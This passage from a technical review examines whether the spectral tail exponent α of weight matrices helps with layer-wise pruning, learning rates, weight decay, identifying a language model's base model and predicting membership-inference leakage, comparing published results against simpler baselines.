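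The size of the largest individual weights might also detect the collapse, and it is a simpler measure than α. Prakash and Martin found outliers in the spectra of the affected layers even after they shuffled the weights, so a few weights may have become enormous. Very large eigenvalues also lower α. Tracking the largest weights over the same run would show whether α adds anything to the simpler measure.

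## Are spectral measures useful for pruning, training and identifying models?

Several methods use the tail exponent α to decide how much to prune each layer of a network or how fast to train it. They usually do better than treating every layer alike, so α is useful in practice. Their success doesn't confirm the heavy-tailed theory, because α also varies with a layer's depth, type and shape, any of which could explain the gains. Researchers have also used spectra to identify the base model another model came from and to estimate how much a model reveals about its training data, neither of which requires α to measure quality.

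### A shared formula

Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, introduced TempBalance, which sets a separate learning rate for each layer. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaPruning*, used the same idea for pruning, and He, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDecay*, used it for weight decay. All three methods estimate α for each layer and then give layer i the value

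base × [s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) · (αᵢ − α_min) / (α_max − α_min)]

The layer with the lowest α gets s₁ times the base value, the layer with the highest gets s₂ times, and the rest fall in between. According to the theory, layers with a low α have already learned more. The methods therefore prune them less and train them with a lower learning rate and less weight decay.

The table applies the formula to three equally large layers with made-up values of α. For pruning, s₁ = 0.8 and s₂ = 1.2, and the base is the value that makes the average equal the target, here 70%. For the learning rate, s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = 1.5, with a base of 0.1. For weight decay, s₁ = 0.67 and s₂ = 3.

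| α | Weights removed | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 58% | 0.05 | 0.67 × base |
| 3.0 | 65% | 0.075 | 1.25 × base |
| 4.5 | 87% | 0.15 | 3 × base |

The formula uses only the relative positions of the layers' α values. Values of 2.50, 2.51 and 2.54 would give exactly the same settings, so negligible differences in α can lead to large differences in how layers are treated. The formula doesn't use the theory's boundaries at 2 and 6, and Zhou and colleagues say they use α to compare layers, not to find an optimal exponent. The success of these methods is therefore not evidence that 2 is the ideal value.

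### Pruning by alpha

AlphaPruning averages α over the matrices in each transformer block and uses the result to decide how many of the block's weights to remove, much as Berlyand and colleagues use a Marchenko–Pastur fit to decide how many to remove. A separate method then chooses which weights to remove. Lu and colleagues compared α with other guides on LLaMA-7B, removing 70% of the weights. The table shows perplexity with two methods for choosing weights, Wanda and SparseGPT. The unpruned model's perplexity is 5.68.

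| Guide for dividing the pruning | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None (same share everywhere) | 85.8 | 26.3 |
| Spectral norm | 246.8 | 29.0 |
| Frobenius norm | 59.8 | 25.0 |
| Stable rank | 41.2 | 24.9 |
| Weighted alpha | 27.6 | 20.0 |
| Unusually large activations (OWL) | 24.6 | 19.5 |
| α | 23.9 | 18.5 |

α is the best guide here and clearly beats stable rank and both norms. Its lead over OWL, an earlier method that needs sample inputs, is small.

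The benefit also depends on how much one prunes and whether one retrains. At 50% with Wanda, perplexity is 7.18 with AlphaPruning and 7.26 with uniform pruning. At 70% with SparseGPT, brief fine-tuning after pruning reduces the gap from 7.8 points to 0.3 (10.95 compared with 11.21). Dividing the pruning well across layers matters most when a large share of the weights is removed without retraining, and such models perform poorly anyway. Correcting α for matrix shape can help further in extreme cases. When Hu and colleagues removed the smallest 70% of LLaMA-13B's weights, their correction lowered perplexity from 2,029 to 414, but the model was still unusable.

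### A rule that uses only depth

In *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got better results without using the spectrum. Their rule prunes the first layer least and increases the share of weights removed by a constant β with each layer. For a 32-layer model with a 70% overall target and a β of 0.01, the share rises from 54.5% in the first layer to 85.5% in the last.

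With Wanda at 70%, this rule gave LLaMA-7B a perplexity of 20.2, compared with 23.9 for AlphaPruning. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 22.2 and 28.9. Huang and colleagues chose β by measuring perplexity on WikiText-2, the same dataset used for these figures, which favors their rule. But the rule also gave higher average accuracy than AlphaPruning on seven other tasks, which they didn't use to choose β. The improvement ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 percentage points across all 16 combinations of model and pruning method.

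They also ran a search that could set the share for each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers separately. After 1,000 trials and about 33 hours, it reached a perplexity of 22.10, while the depth rule reached 22.16 in 18 minutes. Layer-specific information such as α may therefore add little to the depth rule, although 1,000 trials is a small search over 32 layers.

Their explanation is that errors from pruning early layers spread to all later ones. The proof is weaker than the experiments because it assumes that no layer can send an incoming error to zero. But an MLP output matrix has fewer outputs than inputs, so it sends many directions to zero.

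Lu and colleagues show that α in LLaMA-7B tends to be lower in early layers and higher in late ones. AlphaPruning therefore prunes late layers more than early ones, which may account for much of its success. One could test this by subtracting the depth trend from α and checking whether the remaining differences still improve pruning.

Lu and colleagues also found that deleting individual weights works better if heavy-tailed (low-α) layers lose less, but truncating the SVD, as LASER does for single matrices, works better if they lose more. Truncation discards less of a heavy-tailed matrix because the largest singular values hold more of its squared norm. A low α therefore doesn't mean that a layer is generally more important to preserve.

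### Learning rates and weight decay

The original tests of TempBalance used image classifiers that are small by current standards. TempBalance gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training in every setting, averaged over five runs. Zhou and colleagues also tried the spectral norm and weighted alpha in place of α, and both did worse. Computing α once per epoch added about 6% to the training time of one network.

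AlphaDecay extended the approach to language models and recomputed α every 500 steps. The table shows perplexity for four model sizes, using the best of three base values for each method.

| Parameters | No weight decay | Same decay everywhere | AlphaDecay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 33.23 | 32.39 | 31.56 |
| 135 million | 24.60 | 22.99 | 22.55 |
| 350 million | 18.62 | 16.74 | 16.66 |
| 1 billion | 16.11 | 14.66 | 14.55 |

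Most of the benefit comes from using weight decay at all. Varying it according to α lowers perplexity by a further 2.6% in the smallest model and by less than 1% in the two largest.

In the 135-million-parameter model, the gradient norm guided weight decay nearly as well as α. At the base decay value where AlphaDecay did best, perplexity was 23.14 with uniform decay, 22.91 with decay guided by the Frobenius norm, 22.71 with the gradient norm and 22.55 with α. The gradient norm gave almost three quarters of the improvement that α gave. The difference between the two is larger than the usual variation between training runs, so α seems to be slightly better.

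In *One LR Doesn't Fit All*, He, Tu and colleagues (2026) returned to learning rates, using language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Their method, LLR, multiplies the base rate by 1 to 5 depending on α, changes the rates gradually, and stops recomputing α after the first 20% of training. They also tested random and reversed multipliers.

| Learning rates | Perplexity, 135 million parameters | Perplexity, 1 billion parameters |
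|---|---|---|
| Same for all layers | 17.86 | 9.77 |
| TempBalance | 17.19 | Not tested |
| LLR | 17.03 | 9.59 |
| Random | 17.97 | 9.82 |
| LLR reversed | 27.18 | 15.64 |

Random rates were slightly worse than uniform ones, and reversed rates were much worse. The gain therefore depends on which layers get the higher rates, not just on varying the rates across layers.

However, these controls don't separate α from the type of matrix. In these models, attention matrices have a low α, MLP matrices a higher one, and the embedding the highest. Shape alone would produce a similar order, because the attention matrices in the 135-million-parameter model are square and the MLP matrices are elongated. LLR also gives the embedding the highest learning rate whatever its α, and results were worse without this rule.

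An earlier method with a fixed rate for each type of matrix did worse than uniform rates in the smaller model, with a perplexity of 18.54. But it set those rates by how sharply the loss curves along each type's weights, so the rates may have been poor choices. A better control would give every matrix of one type the average rate that LLR assigns to that type. If this worked as well as LLR, measuring α would be unnecessary.

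LLR's gains also shrink with longer training. LLR lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's perplexity by 1.8% after 20 billion tokens but by only 0.3% after 100 billion (from 8.70 to 8.67). Its advantage in average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks fell from 1.9 to 0.7 percentage points. LLR may therefore mainly make models learn faster, which fits He and colleagues' estimate that it speeds up training by up to 1.5 times.

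Of the two methods for language models, LLR lowered α in every type of matrix, while AlphaDecay lowered it in MLP matrices and raised it in attention matrices. Both improved perplexity, so a model can improve even when α rises in some of its matrices.

### Tracing a model to its base

Many public language models are fine-tuned copies of a few base models, and their makers don't always say which base they used. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares models by how α changes from layer to layer. Fine-tuning usually changes singular values very little, so a copy should keep its base model's α profile.

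For each of seven types of weight matrix, they list α from the first layer to the last. They then calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two models' lists and average the seven results:

similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ₇) / 7

For example, suppose that α for the query matrices is 2.5, 3.0, 3.6 and 3.2 across the layers of one four-layer model and 2.7, 3.1, 3.9 and 3.3 in another. The layers rank in the same order in both models, so the query matrices contribute a correlation of 1.

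Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 128 models derived from eight base models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Choosing the most similar base model identified the correct one for 126 of them (98.4%). The errors mostly involved two versions of Mistral-7B. The next table compares the method with the cosine similarity of the weights, using mostly relatives of Llama 2 7B.

| Pair of models | Similarity of α profiles | Similarity of weights |
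|---|---|---|
| Base and fine-tuned versions | 0.97–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Base and copy with strong random noise | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Base and copy with 50% of weights removed | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Base and copy with 70% of weights removed | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Merged model and its three source models | 0.80–0.87 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated models | 0.60–0.92 | 0.01–0.27 |

The strong noise in the second row has the same standard deviation as the weights, but it hardly changes the order of the α values.

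In the last row, the original LLaMA-7B scores 0.92 against Llama 2 7B, although the pair counts as unrelated because the developers trained the two models separately. This is higher than the scores for the merged models and the half-pruned copy, so no threshold can separate related from unrelated models. The method can pick the closest base from a list that contains the right one, but a high score doesn't prove that one model came from another. Separately trained models may score high because α follows a similar pattern with depth in both.

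Directly comparing the weights separates all the pairs in the table, but it is easy to evade. Reordering a model's MLP neurons doesn't affect its output but lowers the MLP weights' similarity score to zero. The α profile stays the same, because reordering rows or columns doesn't change singular values. Multiplying all the query weights by a constant and dividing the key weights by the same constant doesn't change α either.

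Someone could still disguise a copy by rescaling each dimension of a head's value weights differently and undoing it in the output weights, which can change α for both matrices. Zhang and colleagues tested only uniform rescaling. Computing the profile from each head's OV product instead would protect against non-uniform rescaling.

The method can also match models with different numbers of layers. Matching Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 0.26, where lower means more similar, compared with 0.95 for the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. The best match left out four layers of the larger Llama model, which agrees with earlier work that compared the models' activations.

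Zhang and colleagues used the same profiles to predict benchmark scores for 499 models, averaging the scores of the three models with the most similar profiles. The average error on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about 2 points. The predictions are useful, but they aren't evidence that a low α means a good model, because the method doesn't assume any such relationship. With random splits, a model's close relatives can be among the models with known scores, so identifying its family is often enough to predict its score. Leaving out whole families would be a harder test. Within the Llama-2-13B family, the predicted ranking on MMLU wasn't significantly related to the real one, although it was for three other benchmarks.

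### Predicting privacy leakage

A model can reveal whether a particular record, such as a patient's data, was in its training set. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* tests whether spectra can predict this risk without running a full attack.

The study used LiRA (likelihood ratio attack) as ground truth. LiRA trains "shadow" models similar to the target, some with a given record and some without it, then checks which group's results on that record look more like the target's. The study used 64 shadow models and targeted 44 fully connected networks for each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Volkert, a table of numeric data with ten classes.

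The study measured leakage in two ways. Overall success is the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record the model never saw. Strict success is the share of training records the attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most one in 1,000 unseen records. The table shows rank correlations with both. Log α-norm combines α with the size of the eigenvalues.

| Measure | Overall, CIFAR-10 | Overall, Volkert | Strict, CIFAR-10 | Strict, Volkert |
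|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Generalization gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

Stable rank predicts overall success better than the generalization gap does, but it may mostly reflect the size of the network. A random square matrix has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width, or 128 for a width of 512 and 1,024 for a width of 4,096. The networks' layers ranged between these widths, and larger networks can memorize more. The paper suggests that stable rank is mainly a proxy for capacity. It doesn't report how well width or the number of parameters predicts leakage, though both take even less computation to obtain.

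α and log α-norm were the most consistent predictors of strict success, which matters more in a realistic attack. When a high-risk network was compared with a low-risk one, the high-risk network had the lower α about three quarters of the time. α could help decide which models to test first, but it would miss too many high-risk networks to replace the attack.

Combining measures worked well only for overall success. The logarithm of stable rank and the generalization gap together accounted for 82% of the variation on CIFAR-10 and 62% on Volkert, compared with 43% and 38% for the gap alone. For strict success, the best combination accounted for only 19% and 16%. The study fitted and evaluated these combinations on the same 44 networks, so they would probably do worse on new ones. It also didn't test transformers or any attack other than LiRA.
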